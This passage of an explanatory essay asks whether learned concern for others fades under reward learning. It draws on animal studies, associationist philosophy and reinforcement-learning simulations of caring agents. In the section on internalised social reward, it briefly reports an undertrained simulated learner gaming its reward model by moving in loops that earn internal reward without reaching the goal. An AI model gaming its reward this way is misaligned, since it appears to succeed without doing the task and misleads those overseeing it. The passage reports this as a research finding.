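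If the unlearning argument is right, a rat's response to squeaks should fade as it keeps hearing them without being hurt. *Repeated Witnessing of Conspecifics in Pain* (Carrillo, Migliorati and colleagues, 2015) reports that rats froze less over six sessions of watching a cage-mate receive shocks, until they hardly froze at all. But they also yawned more and more, and a drug that blocks the production of stress hormones reduced the yawning. The rats may have found another way to cope with their distress instead of ceasing to feel it.

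### Why adults still have empathy

In the cookie example, the value of Joe's eating would be below 0.0001 after a hundred cookies. Yet by the age of thirty, people have seen others eat, laugh and get hurt many thousands of times, and most still care. Byrnes raised this difficulty himself in a comment on Millidge's essay, where he wrote that the persistence of adult empathy "needs to be explained".

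Millidge partly denied that concern persists. He thinks people lose a lot of empathy with age and experience, and become desensitised to things they see often. Byrnes suspects that they mostly learn to direct their attention away from what upsets them. If Byrnes is right, a nurse hardened to her patients' pain might still feel it whenever she let herself think about it.

Where empathy does last, Millidge suggests that the brain detects the spillover and responds with actual reward, which is positive if the other person is a friend and may be negative if they are an enemy. This weakens his original thesis considerably, because if the brain rewards a parent when her child is happy, her rewards are no longer purely self-regarding. He also agreed with another commenter that the effect "will probably wash out" under strong optimisation, and said he thought developers could strengthen it on purpose.

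Millidge's remarks on psychopathy are better evidence for his side. He notes that people with psychopathy often learn poorly from reinforcement, especially from punishment. If learning from reward removed empathy, poor learners should keep more of it. But psychopathy also often involves an abnormal amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, which could impair both learning and an inborn response to other people.

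Byrnes's own explanation, in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, is that the brain briefly stops learning when it responds to another person's feelings. His example is an employee with a tyrannical boss called Zoe. Part of the employee's brain has learned to recognise stress from times when he was stressed himself. When he notices that Zoe looks stressed, his brain briefly stops attending to his own body, and this part responds to her stress instead. Normally his brain would treat the mismatch with his own state as an error and correct the response, but Byrnes proposes that the learning rate is zero at such moments. In the cookie example, this would mean setting α to 0 whenever Joe eats, so the value would stay at 2 however many cookies he had.

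On this theory, an inborn circuit then turns the other person's apparent feelings into reward. Byrnes later called part of this process "Sympathy Reward" in *Social drives 1*. He regards his proposed circuits as speculative. He and Carauleanu agree that the brain probably has some special mechanism that prevents the unlearning, though neither has shown what it is.

A participant in the discussion of *Against empathy-by-default* suggested that a very social species may need no special mechanism to develop concern for others, because small children depend on other people, whose well-being therefore predicts their own, and being nice is usually rewarded. Byrnes replied that people readily drop habits that no longer serve them. As a child he wasn't allowed to drive, but when he was old enough he started driving without a second thought. Concern of this kind begins as a means to reward, and people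 disagree about whether it can become an end that outlasts the reward.

### Which learners the argument applies to

The argument works for a learner that keeps learning, often sees how others are doing, can tell them from itself, and gets no reward from their welfare either immediately or later. If such a learner comes to value another's welfare by accident, the value will shrink towards 0.

What a learner loses by helping matters more if it adjusts its policy directly. In the simplest policy-gradient method, a reward of 0 leaves the learner exactly as likely to help as before. If helping loses it 1 unit, the reward is −1, and a learner with α = 0.5 that helps 73% of the time would help about 70% of the time after one such act. In practice, developers often have the method compare each reward with the average, so even help with a reward of 0 can count as a loss if the learner usually earns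 more by doing something else.

Parents meet most of the conditions. They go on learning, they see their children every day, and they can tell their children's hunger from their own. Since many of them still care, either their children's welfare brings them reward or their brains protect some values from correction. The experiments on mice and rats make the first explanation plausible for mammals generally, and both could be true.

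Under either explanation, learning can still contribute to care. If a baby's contentment brings its father enough reward, the same formula that lowered the value of Joe's cookies will raise the value the father places on feeding the baby.

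## Whether concern learned as a means can last as an end

Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, describes a mother who dreads having a child and feels nothing for him when he arrives. She looks after him only because she fears the neighbours and the law, or hopes that he will support her in old age. Looking after him gradually makes her love him. Years later he has become a criminal who drains her savings, and the neighbours criticise her for indulging him. She still stands by him, although none of her original reasons for looking after him applies any more.

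If Allport is right, care can begin as a means to something the carer wants for herself and become an end. But if learners who seek reward for themselves unlearn concern for others when it goes unrewarded, a mother who began looking after her son for her own benefit should lose interest once that benefit stops. If she still cares for him, either something else rewards her or learning can produce a desire that lasts without reward.

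### Hartley and Mill on association

In *Observations on Man* (1749), the English physician David Hartley argued that the mind links things it repeatedly experiences together. On his account, children get food, warmth and play from other people, so they come to take pleasure in those people and eventually in the happiness of those people. He thought this pleasure could in time become independent of any hope of return, and that his theory therefore proved that disinterested benevolence exists.

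John Stuart Mill also argued, in chapter 4 of *Utilitarianism* (1861), that people can come to want for its own sake what they first wanted as a means. Money is worth only what it will buy, and people first want it for that reason, but some come to want money itself more than anything they could buy with it. Mill thought the same could happen with virtue. People first act well to get pleasure or, more often, to avoid pain, and association then makes acting well seem good in itself. Mill also held that people ultimately want only happiness. He saw no conflict, because he counted virtue as part of the happiness of anyone who had come to want it for its own sake.

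Misers are weak evidence that something first valued as a means can last as an end. A miser's coins can still buy things, and he presumably spends a few each week on bread, so money stays linked to pleasure. He may also enjoy the feeling of safety that money gives him. A better test would be whether a miser stranded on an island with nothing to buy would still be hoarding coins ten years later.

Mill doubted that learned moral associations would last unaided. In chapter 3 of *Utilitarianism*, he wrote that purely artificial ones give way, as people become more educated, to "the dissolving force of analysis". For example, a man might stop pitying beggars once he realises that he pities them only because his father used to praise him for it. But Mill thought people also have a natural desire for unity with one another, which moral education can build on. On his view, association can extend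 concern for others, but only with the support of something inborn.

### Allport's functional autonomy

Gordon Allport, an American personality psychologist, argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but stop depending on them, as a full-grown tree no longer lives on its seed. He called this *functional autonomy*. "Whatever bond remains, is historical, not functional," he wrote. He was arguing against theories, including Freud's, that trace every adult motive to a few instincts or needs. He thought egoism "a callow and superficial philosophy of behavior", because if motives could not change, children would stay as selfish as they began.

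Many of Allport's examples come from everyday life, such as the wealthy banker who once went to sea to earn a living and still longs for the sea. Others come from experiments, in which rats that had learned a habit when hungry often performed it when full. Olson irritated rats' ears with collodion, a liquid that dries to a film, which made the rats clean them. A month after the experiment began, the irritation had gone but the rats were still making a great many cleaning movements. In industry, workers who had sped up for a special incentive kept up the pace after it ended.

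Like Adams's overtrained rats, these rats and workers may have been acting from habit alone. The examples therefore support Allport's claim that behaviour can outlast the motive that started it, but not his larger claim that a new motive takes over.

Allport knew that extinction is normal, but he pointed out that a single accident can cause a lifelong phobia even if nothing similar happens again. This may be because people avoid what they fear. A man who is terrified of trains never boards one, so he never has the uneventful journeys that might correct his fear. The mother in Allport's example cannot preserve her love by avoidance, because she keeps interacting with her son.

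The psychologist William McDougall objected that if practice turned means into ends, people would be most driven to use the skills they had practised most, yet adults dress themselves every day without developing a passion for it. Allport replied that an activity drives people only while it is incomplete. Someone learning to drive is eager to practise, whereas an experienced driver just wants to get somewhere. On his account, interests such as science and love last because they are never finished. This partly fits parental care, since a child always needs something else. But incompleteness alone doesn't seem to be enough, since laundry is never finished either and few parents come to love doing it.

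An ordinary learning rule can produce a short-lived version of what Allport describes. Suppose that each time the mother feeds her baby, her neighbours soon show approval, which gives her a reward of 4. If γ, which makes later reward count for less, is 0.9, the value she places on the baby's being fed approaches 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. She can then act on this stored value without thinking about the neighbours.

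Suppose she moves to a town where nobody notices what she does.

- If she plans every feed by predicting how much approval it will bring, she loses her reason to feed the baby as soon as she moves.
- If she relies on the stored value and her learning rate is 0.1, the value falls by a tenth with every unnoticed feed. It is about 1.3 after ten feeds and 0.4 after twenty.

For a few days, the mother who relies on the stored value feeds her baby as if this mattered to her in itself. But a value that fades within days can't explain a love that lasts for decades, so either other rewards replaced the neighbours' approval or something stopped the value from fading.

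Other rewards may well have replaced the ones that first motivated the mother. By the time the neighbours lose interest, the baby has learned to smile at her, and looking after him may have changed her body in the ways Gopnik describes. Allport shows that her original motives have gone, but not that she gets no reward from her son. If she still enjoys his rare visits, her love may depend on that enjoyment.

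### Slote's case for egoism

The philosopher Michael Slote's *An empirical basis for psychological egoism* (1964) starts from behaviourist theories, such as Hull's and B. F. Skinner's, in which functional autonomy never happens. In these theories, all later motives come from a few basically selfish drives and never become independent of them. Slote argued that psychological egoism may therefore have a basis in the facts of human psychology, although psychologists still disputed the theories.

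Egoists have also argued from how people raise children. In the philosopher Joel Feinberg's summary, adults use rewards and punishments to teach children good behaviour, and people in general behave well only when it benefits them, so self-interest probably motivates them. This argument relies heavily on where good behaviour comes from. Slote's argument is stronger because it also addresses what sustains a motive now.

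Suppose a teacher wants her pupils to learn, but would stop wanting this after several years without pay, thanks or pleasant company. An egoist could conclude that her concern for the pupils has only ever been an extension of her self-interest.

This doesn't follow. Garson's point that a desire need not be for the thing that sustains it applies to pay and thanks as well as to pleasure. Suppose a school offers the teacher the same pay and a class that will thank her warmly but learn nothing. If she ultimately wants thanks, she has no reason to turn the offer down. If she wants her pupils to learn, she has a good reason to refuse, even though this desire would have faded long ago without thanks. Similarly, people who go without sleep for long enough may stop caring about their friends, but this doesn't mean that caring about friends is a desire for sleep.

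Egoism is the claim that people's ultimate wants are all selfish. A strict behaviourist might reply that the teacher's desire is only a tendency to teach in certain situations, but this wouldn't support egoism, because a theory without ultimate wants can't show that they are all selfish.

So even if Hull and Skinner were right, the teacher could care about her pupils for their own sake. But her concern would be fragile, lasting only as long as she kept getting the food, comfort or praise that supported it. How fragile it would be in practice depends on whether basic rewards are really as few and selfish as these theories imply.

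### Harlow's monkeys

A baby's love for its mother was a standard example of a learned motive. According to the theory, the baby comes to want its mother because it associates her with being fed. The American psychologist Harry Harlow tested this in the 1950s by separating newborn rhesus monkeys from their mothers and giving each of them two artificial ones, one made of bare wire and the other covered in soft cloth. The cloth mother provided milk for four of the monkeys, and the wire mother provided it for another four.

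In Harlow's experiments, infant monkeys spent most of their time clinging to a cloth mother, whether she or a wire mother supplied their milk. The monkeys fed by the wire mother went to her for little besides milk, and they ran to the cloth mother when Harlow frightened them with a mechanical toy. If love came from feeding, they should have become attached to the wire mother. Harlow also pointed out that learned drives usually fade quickly once the original reward stops, while people's affection for their mothers often lasts all their lives.

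The cloth-mother experiment is strong evidence against deriving attachment from feeding, but it is not evidence of concern for others. A soft surface comforts the infant itself, and a cloth mother has no welfare to be concerned about. An egoist could add contact to the list of basic rewards. But Hull's list seemed complete until experiments like this one showed that something was missing, so psychologists cannot safely assume that nothing on the full list concerns anyone else.

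Harlow's group later studied female rhesus monkeys that had grown up without real mothers or companions. Many ignored or attacked their own babies, although some looked after a second baby better than the first. Maternal care in rhesus monkeys evidently needs some social experience to develop normally. The deprived monkeys may have missed a chance to learn concern for others, but years of isolation could equally have damaged an inborn capacity for it. The improvement with second babies resembles the change in Allport's reluctant mother, though it doesn't show what the monkeys had come to want.

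### Pairing another's happiness with one's own reward

In *Reward Association With Mental States Shapes Empathy and Prosocial Behavior*, Zhang and Hackel (2025) tried to use rewards to produce concern for another. In four online experiments with 1,500 adults in the United States, they linked participants' winnings to a character's feelings. The character's happiness predicted a gain for some participants, while the link was reversed for others.

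In the experiment Wachtel describes in *How the Brain Learns to Care*, participants saw a cartoon character in everyday situations, such as playing with a dog or falling off a bicycle. After each scene, a number on the screen showed what they had gained or lost. Later they saw new scenes with the same character, which brought them no reward. Those who had gained from its happiness still reported stronger empathy. They also worked harder to earn rewards while viewing its positive emotions.

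In the final experiment, participants chose gift cards for the character, knowing which ones it would like. Sometimes choosing a card it liked meant losing points. Participants who had learned to associate its happiness with reward were more likely to choose a card it liked despite the loss, or at least hesitated longer before choosing a different one. They were therefore not pleasing the character only to earn points.

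Zhang and Hackel's explanation is that people can attach value to another's happiness itself, not only to particular signs of it, such as a smile. A value attached only to smiles would not extend to a friend's good news in a letter. According to *Empathy can be taught through simple reward training* (2025), the character had no facial features, so participants had to infer its feelings from the situation. Smiles do affect people from very early in life. Gęsiarz and Crockett, in *Goal-directed, habitual and Pavlovian prosocial behavior*, cite findings that two-day-old babies look longer at happy faces than at fearful or neutral ones, and that smiling faces make adults more willing to help.

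Wachtel calls the effect subtle but meaningful. Some of the difference between the groups may have come from participants who lost money when the character was happy and so learned to care less about it. The experiment also shows only that participants would give up a few points or cents to help a cartoon character. It didn't test whether they would make larger sacrifices, such as losing sleep.

It is also unclear how long the effect would last. The training took only a few minutes, and researchers still need to find out how well the effect holds up over longer periods and in face-to-face meetings. The results fit both a lasting desire and a fading one, because a fading desire would still have influenced choices made soon after the rewards stopped, just as the mother who has moved to a new town goes on feeding her baby for a while.

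The participants were also adults who had learned to care about people long before the experiment. The training may have changed whom they favoured without teaching them a new kind of concern. Hackel suggests that people may learn to feel good when someone else is happy. If the participants did, a hedonist could say that they gave up points for this feeling.

In *Connected in bad times and in good times*, Saulin, Ting and colleagues (2024) had women watch another person receive painful stimulation, often at first and then rarely, and rate throughout how close they felt to her. The closeness that developed while she was often in pain remained stable when the pain became rare. This suggests that feelings about another person can outlast the events that produced them. But people can feel close to someone without wanting to help her, and the closeness in this study had not come from a reward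 to the participant.

### Internalising a caregiver's rewards

Parents praise a child for sharing toys, but they won't always be there to do so. If praise were the only thing that made sharing worthwhile, the child should stop sharing once the praise ends. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) propose in *Value Internalization* that children keep sharing because they learn to reward themselves as their parents would.

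One test of the idea used a simulated learner in a five-by-five grid. Each forward move carried a penalty of 0.045, and during the first phase a simulated caregiver gave the learner a reward of 0.4 whenever it reached a green square. A route with five forward moves therefore brought a total penalty of 5 × 0.045 = 0.225 and a net reward of 0.175. After 6,000 rounds the caregiver left, and the same route then brought only the penalty, while staying put brought none. An ordinary reinforcement learner, which had been reaching the square reliably, soon stopped going there.

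Rong and Kleiman-Weiner gave another version of the learner an extra neural network, the *internalised social reward model*. While the caregiver is present, this network learns to predict how much reward the caregiver will give for each action in each situation. Once the caregiver has gone, its predictions serve as reward. The learner's total reward is

U = Rₑ + P × Rₛ + (1 − P) × Rᵢ

where Rₑ is the reward from the environment (here, the cost of moving), Rₛ is the caregiver's reward and Rᵢ is the internal reward. P is 1 while the caregiver is present and 0 afterwards. A well-trained network predicts close to 0.4 for reaching the green square, so the journey stays worthwhile. This learner kept reaching the square as often as one whose caregiver never left.

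The internal reward also let the learner keep learning. After training in grids with one obstacle, it practised alone in grids with five. It did better there than a copy that had stopped learning, and about as well as one that still received the caregiver's real rewards.

In another task, the caregiver rewarded the learner for helping a second agent reach the green square. A boulder blocked the agent's path, and the learner could move it. The caregiver gave the reward only when the agent arrived. When the caregiver left after 2,400 rounds, the ordinary learner stopped helping, but the one with the internal model kept clearing the path in grids it had not seen.

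This model partly explains how a means could become an end. At first the learner helps because a caregiver rewards it for helping. Later its own reward function responds to the other agent's success, and it keeps helping despite the penalty for moving, even though nobody rewards it from outside. It still receives reward, so it hasn't become independent of reward in Allport's sense, but the events that reward it now include the other agent's success.

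The researchers built in much of what makes this work. They assumed that the learner finds the caregiver's feedback rewarding and added a separate network to store it. They also made the learner treat the caregiver's absence as missing information. If the network had kept training after the caregiver left and recorded a reward of 0 for every good deed, it would have learned that good deeds are worth nothing.

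Real parents don't usually disappear suddenly. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner cite evidence that people teaching with rewards reduce them once the learner has understood. A mother who stops praising her son for sharing is still present, so the model as described would record her silence as a low reward and gradually lower its own reward. To keep his concern, the boy would have to understand that his mother stopped praising him because she now expects him to share.

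Too little training causes another problem. When the researchers trained the internal model on only a twelfth of the data, the learner's internal reward went up after the caregiver left, but it reached the green square less often. The learner exploited the model's errors by moving in loops that earned internal reward without reaching the square. Similarly, a badly brought-up child might feel generous after promising to share its toys, but never share them. Each doubling of the number of social rewards cut the model's prediction error to about a tenth of its previous value.

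Even plentiful praise can teach the wrong end if it comes at the wrong moment. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that a caregiver might more naturally reward the learner for moving the boulder, since the learner then has nothing left to do. But the learner would then come to value moving boulders, whether or not anyone was trying to get past. Similarly, a child who is praised for every apology might learn to care about saying sorry and not about the sister they have upset. To avoid this, a child has to work out why their parents approve of an action.

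### Protecting a desire one already has

Someone who already cares about another person can also try to keep caring, much as Turner's robot keeps its desire to tidy by leaving the reward button alone. Whether this works depends on how the person judges the future.

Suppose someone offers a new father an addictive drug. A night feed is worth 2 to him, as in the earlier example with w = 1. After the first dose he would crave the drug, and each later dose would bring him a reward of 6, so he would spend his nights on the drug and leave his daughter hungry. He doesn't crave it yet, so a night on the drug is worth 0 by his present desires.

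- If he judges the future by his present desires, he compares 2 with 0 and refuses the drug.
- If he adds up the reward he will receive, he compares 2 with 6 and takes it.

A learner that only stores values from past experience can't refuse the drug for this reason, because it can't predict what the first dose would do.

Gradual loss of concern is harder to prevent than a single temptation. Suppose the father gets no reward from his daughter's welfare, and every unrewarded feed reduces w by 2%. He gets up as long as w is above 0.6. Since w starts at 1, it falls below 0.6 after 26 feeds, and within a few weeks he will stay in bed. He can't protect his concern by avoiding these feeds, because his daughter would go unfed.

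The father could try to make feeding his daughter more rewarding instead. He might ask his wife to tell him when she is grateful, or join a group of parents who admire devoted fathers. Wachtel reports that the researchers suggest empathy often grows in families and teams because one person's success there tends to benefit everyone. If he understood this, he could look for situations in which he gains when his daughter does.

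Concern may also last without any planning. Allport cites research in which people with strong artistic interests noticed and remembered more items about art when they looked through a newspaper. Likewise, a father who cares about his daughter will probably notice that she has gained weight or learned to hold a spoon. If her progress pleases him, noticing it will strengthen his concern. If it doesn't, he will need praise from other people to sustain his concern, and he will have to arrange that praise in the first few weeks, while he still cares enough to do so.

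## Building care into the reward function

A father who enjoys his daughter's progress from the start doesn't need to arrange praise from other people. His reward function keeps rewarding him for looking after her, so there is no reason to expect his concern to fade. Natural selection could have given parents a reward function like this. Whether it did depends partly on which inborn reward functions lead animals, through learning, to leave the most surviving descendants.

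### Which reward functions evolution favours

One might expect evolution to do best by rewarding animals for reproductive success itself. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave a precise way of checking this. Their *optimal reward* framework contains two searches, one inside the other: each animal searches for a good policy during its life, and evolution searches for a good reward function over generations. The optimal reward function is

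r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

where r is a candidate reward function and h is the life history of an animal that learns from r. F(h) is the fitness this history produces, and E means the average over the environments the animal might be born into. Fitness appears only in evolution's search, and the animal itself learns from r.

Singh and colleagues later tested the framework on a simulated bird that lived for 10,000 steps in a grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and the bird could see it only from the same square. Eating the worm added 1 to the bird's fitness, and a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other corridors. The bird planned its actions using a model of its surroundings. Its reward could include a term for eating and a term for doing something it had not done recently in that place.

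| Reward function | Weight on eating | Weight on doing something new | Worms eaten, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| No reward, so the bird acts at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best one in the search | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating did far worse than a bird that wandered at random. Its model treated what the bird could see as the complete state of its environment, so the bird kept expecting worms where it had found them before and got stuck. The best reward function put almost seven times as much weight on novelty as on eating, although novelty doesn't directly increase fitness.

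Rewarding fitness alone failed because the bird could not work out what would lead to it. Singh and colleagues cite a similar argument by the economists Samuelson and Swinkels. Someone who fully understood how the world works would leave the most descendants by aiming only for descendants, but with a poorer understanding it helps to value intermediate things such as eating and sex. A child's health could be another, since a new mother can tell whether her baby is gaining weight long before she has grandchildren to count.

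Within this framework, an inborn reward for a child's health is no more mysterious than one for food. Singh and colleagues point out that all inborn rewards are only predictors of evolutionary success, some more direct than others. So there is no reason in principle to expect a list of basic rewards like Hull's to concern only the animal itself.

The framework identifies which reward function would be best but doesn't show that evolution found it. Singh and colleagues searched sets of candidates by computer. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) comes closer to natural selection by simulating agents that inherit a reward function from a parent and learn from it while they forage. Births and deaths depend on each agent's own age and energy rather than on a central selection procedure. But these experiments involve feeding and movement, while care involves a second animal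 with its own interests.

### How much weight a child's good should get

An inborn reward can target the right thing but have the wrong strength. In a 2009 experiment, Singh and colleagues put agents in a grid with food in one corner and water in another. Only eating added to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions, and every one that beat the best purely fitness-based function made thirst unpleasant. The best difference in reward between being thirsty and not was only about 0.04. Some functions rewarded quenching thirst so heavily that agents were rarely thirsty but achieved low fitness.

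A parent's reward for her child's good can also be too weak or too strong. Suppose a gene sets w, the weight of the child's good in the parent's reward. The child has a one-in-two chance of inheriting the parent's copy of the gene, which biologists call a *relatedness* of 0.5. A gain to the child therefore does half as much to spread the gene as an equal gain to the parent. Selection favours helping if half the child's gain is more than the parent's loss, a condition known as Hamilton's rule.

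In this invented example, getting up at night always lowers the parent's fitness by 3 units. It raises the child's fitness by 8 units if the child has a fever, and by 5 on an ordinary night.

- On a fever night, the net effect on the gene is 0.5 × 8 − 3 = 1, so selection favours getting up.
- On an ordinary night, it is 0.5 × 5 − 3 = −0.5, so selection favours staying in bed.

The parent doesn't calculate any of this. She gets up if her reward for doing so, −3 + w × the child's gain, is above 0. This happens on a fever night if w is above 3/8 = 0.375, and on an ordinary night if w is above 3/5 = 0.6. Selection therefore favours a weight between 0.375 and 0.6, with which she gets up only on fever nights.

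| Weight w | Fever night | Ordinary night | Net effect on the gene over one night of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Stays in bed | Stays in bed | 0 |
| 0.5 | Gets up | Stays in bed | 1 |
| 0.7 | Gets up | Gets up | 0.5 |

The best weight needn't equal the relatedness, since weights of 0.4 and 0.55 lead to the same behaviour as 0.5.

Many real parents get up on ordinary nights too. The example may exaggerate how much fitness they lose by doing so, because it assumes that a parent's discomfort accurately measures her loss of fitness. Suppose cold and tiredness still take 3 from her reward, but a broken night lowers her fitness by only 1. Half of the child's gain of 5 is now more than the parent's loss of fitness, so selection favours getting up on ordinary nights, which requires a w above 3/5 = 0.6. If the child only wants company and would gain 1, half of that is less than the parent's loss,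 so selection favours staying in bed, which requires a w below 3/1 = 3. A parent with a w of 2 would then give her child's good twice the weight of her own comfort and lose no fitness by it.

The best weight can also be higher when the learner is short-sighted. If the parent's learning process counts the child's gains at half their size because they come later, the original limits of 0.375 and 0.6 double to 0.75 and 1.2. Sorg, Singh and Lewis claim more generally in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that well-designed internal rewards can improve a limited agent's performance.

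### Evolving rewards in groups

Strangers have a relatedness close to 0, so Hamilton's rule favours a w of 0 for them. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) looked for ways around this in two simulated five-player games. In Cleanup, players collect apples worth 1 each, while waste builds up in a separate aquifer and slows, then eventually stops, the growth of apples. A player can clean up the waste, but has to leave the apples to do so and earns nothing for it. In Harvest, apples regrow only where some are left, so players who quickly take them all leave less for everyone later. Players can also spend 1 point to take 50 from another player, which lets them punish free-riders.

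Each player's total reward was what it earned in the game plus an extra reward, which a tiny neural network calculated from how well all five players were doing. In one version, the network used the players' recent earnings, and an apple counted for half as much after about 27 steps. In another, it used the earnings each player expected. Players learned their policies from the total reward, while simulated evolution adjusted the networks that calculated the extra reward.

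According to evolutionary theory, altruism won't evolve here if every player has its own reward network and meets partners at random. A player whose network rewards cleaning will spend its time at the aquifer while selfish players eat the apples. Wang and colleagues therefore tried matching players by how cooperative they had recently been, so that cleaners mostly played with other cleaners. This matching requires a reliable signal of cooperativeness, which is often unavailable.

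In their other solution, Wang and colleagues gave all five players in a game the same reward network. They then selected policies by what individual players earned, and reward networks by what the whole group earned. They report that this resolved the dilemmas without anyone designing the extra reward by hand.

For the reward network, this arrangement works like a relatedness of 1. If one player gives up 3 and another gains 5, the network they share has a net gain of 2. Natural selection has no such rule for grouping people who share a reward function. Shared upbringing might have a similar effect if it leads people to find the same things rewarding, and Wang and colleagues discuss their results partly in terms of cultural evolution.

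The extra reward also doesn't have to reflect concern for others. Wang and colleagues compare its main settings to people's dislike of having more than others and their dislike of having less. A player penalised only for having less could gain reward if everyone else lost their apples.

*Emerging Social Awareness* (Sequeira, Melo and colleagues, 2011) applied the optimal reward framework to pairs of agents looking for food. An agent gained 1 unit of fitness for each step it was full and lost 0.15 for each step it was hungry. Besides a reward for fitness, its reward function could include two social rewards, both for leaving food alone if it had been the last to eat. The first applied only if the other agent was there and eating, while the second applied even if the agent was alone. Eating out of turn brought a penalty.

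Sequeira and colleagues searched for the mix of rewards that gave the pair the highest combined fitness over 100,000 steps.

| Situation | Combined fitness, food reward only | Combined fitness, best mix |
|---|---|---|
| One food source, with the last to eat starting nearer to it | −4,029.9 | 2,355.8 |
| Two food sources | 13,629.1 | 13,969.9 |
| One food source, with one agent always winning a contest over it | 441.7 | 8,019.2 |

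When food was scarce and agents had only the food reward, one of them typically starved. An agent hungry for the whole run would have lost 15,000 units. Social rewards helped much less when there were two food sources, because both agents could eat at once.

The stronger agent in the last situation could have kept all the food, so sharing probably reduced its fitness. Sequeira and colleagues report that the social rewards had little impact on individual fitness, but the figures they give are totals for the pair. Choosing rewards by the pair's total fitness makes sense for close relatives, and Sequeira and colleagues compare the outcome to evolution among siblings. The result is weaker evidence about unrelated animals, because selection would favour a strong animal that didn't share.

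The social rewards also depended on taking turns, not on the other agent's welfare. An agent could earn one by standing next to food without eating, even if its partner was far away and had just eaten.

### Agents that share food

A more direct way to build in care is to make one agent's reward depend on another's condition. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024) tested this in a simulation based on experiments with capuchin monkeys, in which a monkey with food could share it through a mesh with a monkey that had none. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) extended the work to agents that had to infer their partner's condition.

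The simplest version has a Possessor, which controls the food, and a Partner, which can do nothing. Each has high or low energy. At each step, an agent with high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low energy, where it stays until it eats. The Possessor can eat or pass food to the Partner. If either agent has low energy for ten steps in a row, the run ends.

The Possessor is rewarded for reducing its *drive*, a number that measures how far it is from its ideal condition. The drive is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.00 when its energy is low, so recovering from low energy reduces the drive by about 2.94. Yoshida and Man trained four kinds of Possessor, 20 times each.

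| Can it observe the Partner's energy? | Does its drive include the Partner's? | Does it learn to keep both alive? |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No |
| Yes | No | No |
| No | Yes, at half weight | Yes, by passing food often |
| Yes | Yes, at half weight | Yes, mostly by passing food when the Partner needs it |

A rough calculation shows why the weight mattered. Suppose the Possessor has high energy and the Partner has low energy. If the Possessor passes the food instead of eating it, it has a 10% chance of dropping to low energy, an expected loss of 0.1 × 2.94 = 0.29. If its drive includes the Partner's, it also gains 0.5 × 2.94 = 1.47, so passing the food is worthwhile. If its drive doesn't include the Partner's, it gains nothing by passing the food, even when it can see that the Partner is starving.

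Yoshida and Man concluded in 2024 that helping requires some motivation beyond keeping one's own body in balance. That conclusion is broader than their experiment supports, because they designed a situation in which eating was always best for the Possessor's own energy and the Partner could never return a favour. The Possessor also had no reason to keep the Partner alive to prevent the run from ending, because a well-fed Possessor earned no reward for merely continuing to exist.

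Another of their environments gave a selfish agent slightly more to gain from helping. Both agents could move around, collect food and feed each other, and either might have an accident that left it unable to move until the other fed it. Keeping a partner healthy could therefore benefit an agent later. Again, only agents with a shared drive learned to help. But the chance of having an accident within 100 steps was only about 5%, and the agents discounted a reward 300 steps away to about 5% of its size. A parent who hopes for support in old age has a much stronger self-regarding reason to help than these agents had. The experiments therefore leave open whether self-regarding reward can teach helping when the helper has more to gain, but they do show that a moderate weight on another's need is enough to make an agent help.

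In the first experiments, the simulation gave the Possessor the Partner's energy level. In 2025, Yoshida and Man instead gave each agent an outward expression, a set of five numbers that depended on its energy in the same way for both agents. The Possessor had access to its own energy and expression, so it could learn to infer energy from expression. It then used this to infer the Partner's energy from the Partner's expression.

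The test used a corridor five squares long, with food at one end and the Partner at the other. Energy fell steadily, so an agent that started at the ideal level and never ate would have lasted about 333 steps. Pairs whose Possessor only observed the Partner survived for about 350 steps, which suggests that the Partner got almost no food. Pairs with a shared drive survived for about 2,150 steps, and pairs with both a shared drive and observation survived for between 2,600 and 2,800.

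Like the brains in Millidge's theory, the Possessor used its experience of itself to estimate how the Partner was doing. But its reward function also included that estimate. When the Partner recovered, the Possessor received real reward, so later learning created no pressure to remove the value it placed on helping.

In the corridor, Possessors with a shared drive kept the pair alive for well over 1,000 steps even when they had never learned to read expressions and relied on a random interpretation of them. This did not happen in the simpler environment. The result is hard to interpret, but Yoshida and Man suspect it has to do with energy varying continuously in the corridor, and they think it needs more experiments.

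### Byrnes's "Sympathy Reward"

Yoshida and Man could connect the Partner's expression to the Possessor's drive because they wrote the program. It is harder to see how genes could do the same for a parent. As Byrnes explains in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, people learn their concepts during their lives, so the thought "my daughter is hungry" is a pattern of activity in the cortex that didn't exist when the parent was born. Since genes can't specify this pattern in advance, they can't contain a rule that attaches reward to it.

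Byrnes thinks that evolution solved the problem with crude inborn detectors and a learning process that lets other cues trigger the same reactions. In his spider example, a circuit in the brainstem responds to a small skittering shape by making a person jittery and drawing their attention to it. Another part of the brain learns which thoughts accompany this reaction. Without the shift of attention, someone who was daydreaming about a singer when the spider appeared might become jittery about the singer. After this learning, being told that there is a spider behind the sofa is enough to set off the reaction.

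He suggests that people also have inborn detectors for human faces, voices and ways of moving. Through the same kind of learning, just thinking of a person comes to activate a signal that marks the thought as about someone else. In the earlier example, this signal starts the employee's response to his boss Zoe's stress.

*Social drives 1* also explains why the learning has to affect the reward itself. Suppose seeing a spider is unpleasant but knowing about a hidden one brings no negative reward. People might at first avoid hidden spiders because they resemble visible ones, but they would soon learn that the feeling goes away when they shut their eyes. If believing that a spider is nearby also produces negative reward, they will keep avoiding hidden spiders.

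The same applies to a father who hears at work that his daughter has a fever. If his reward function responds to what he believes, the news brings him negative reward, and he continues to care about her when he can't see her. If it responded only to the sight and sound of her, any worry carried over from seeing her ill would fade like the value of Joe's cookies.

Byrnes uses the term *Sympathy Reward* for the part of this system that makes it pleasant when friends and people we admire seem happy, and unpleasant when they seem to suffer. In the earlier formula, w varies from person to person and from moment to moment. It is larger for people who seem important and negative for enemies, whose suffering is then rewarding.

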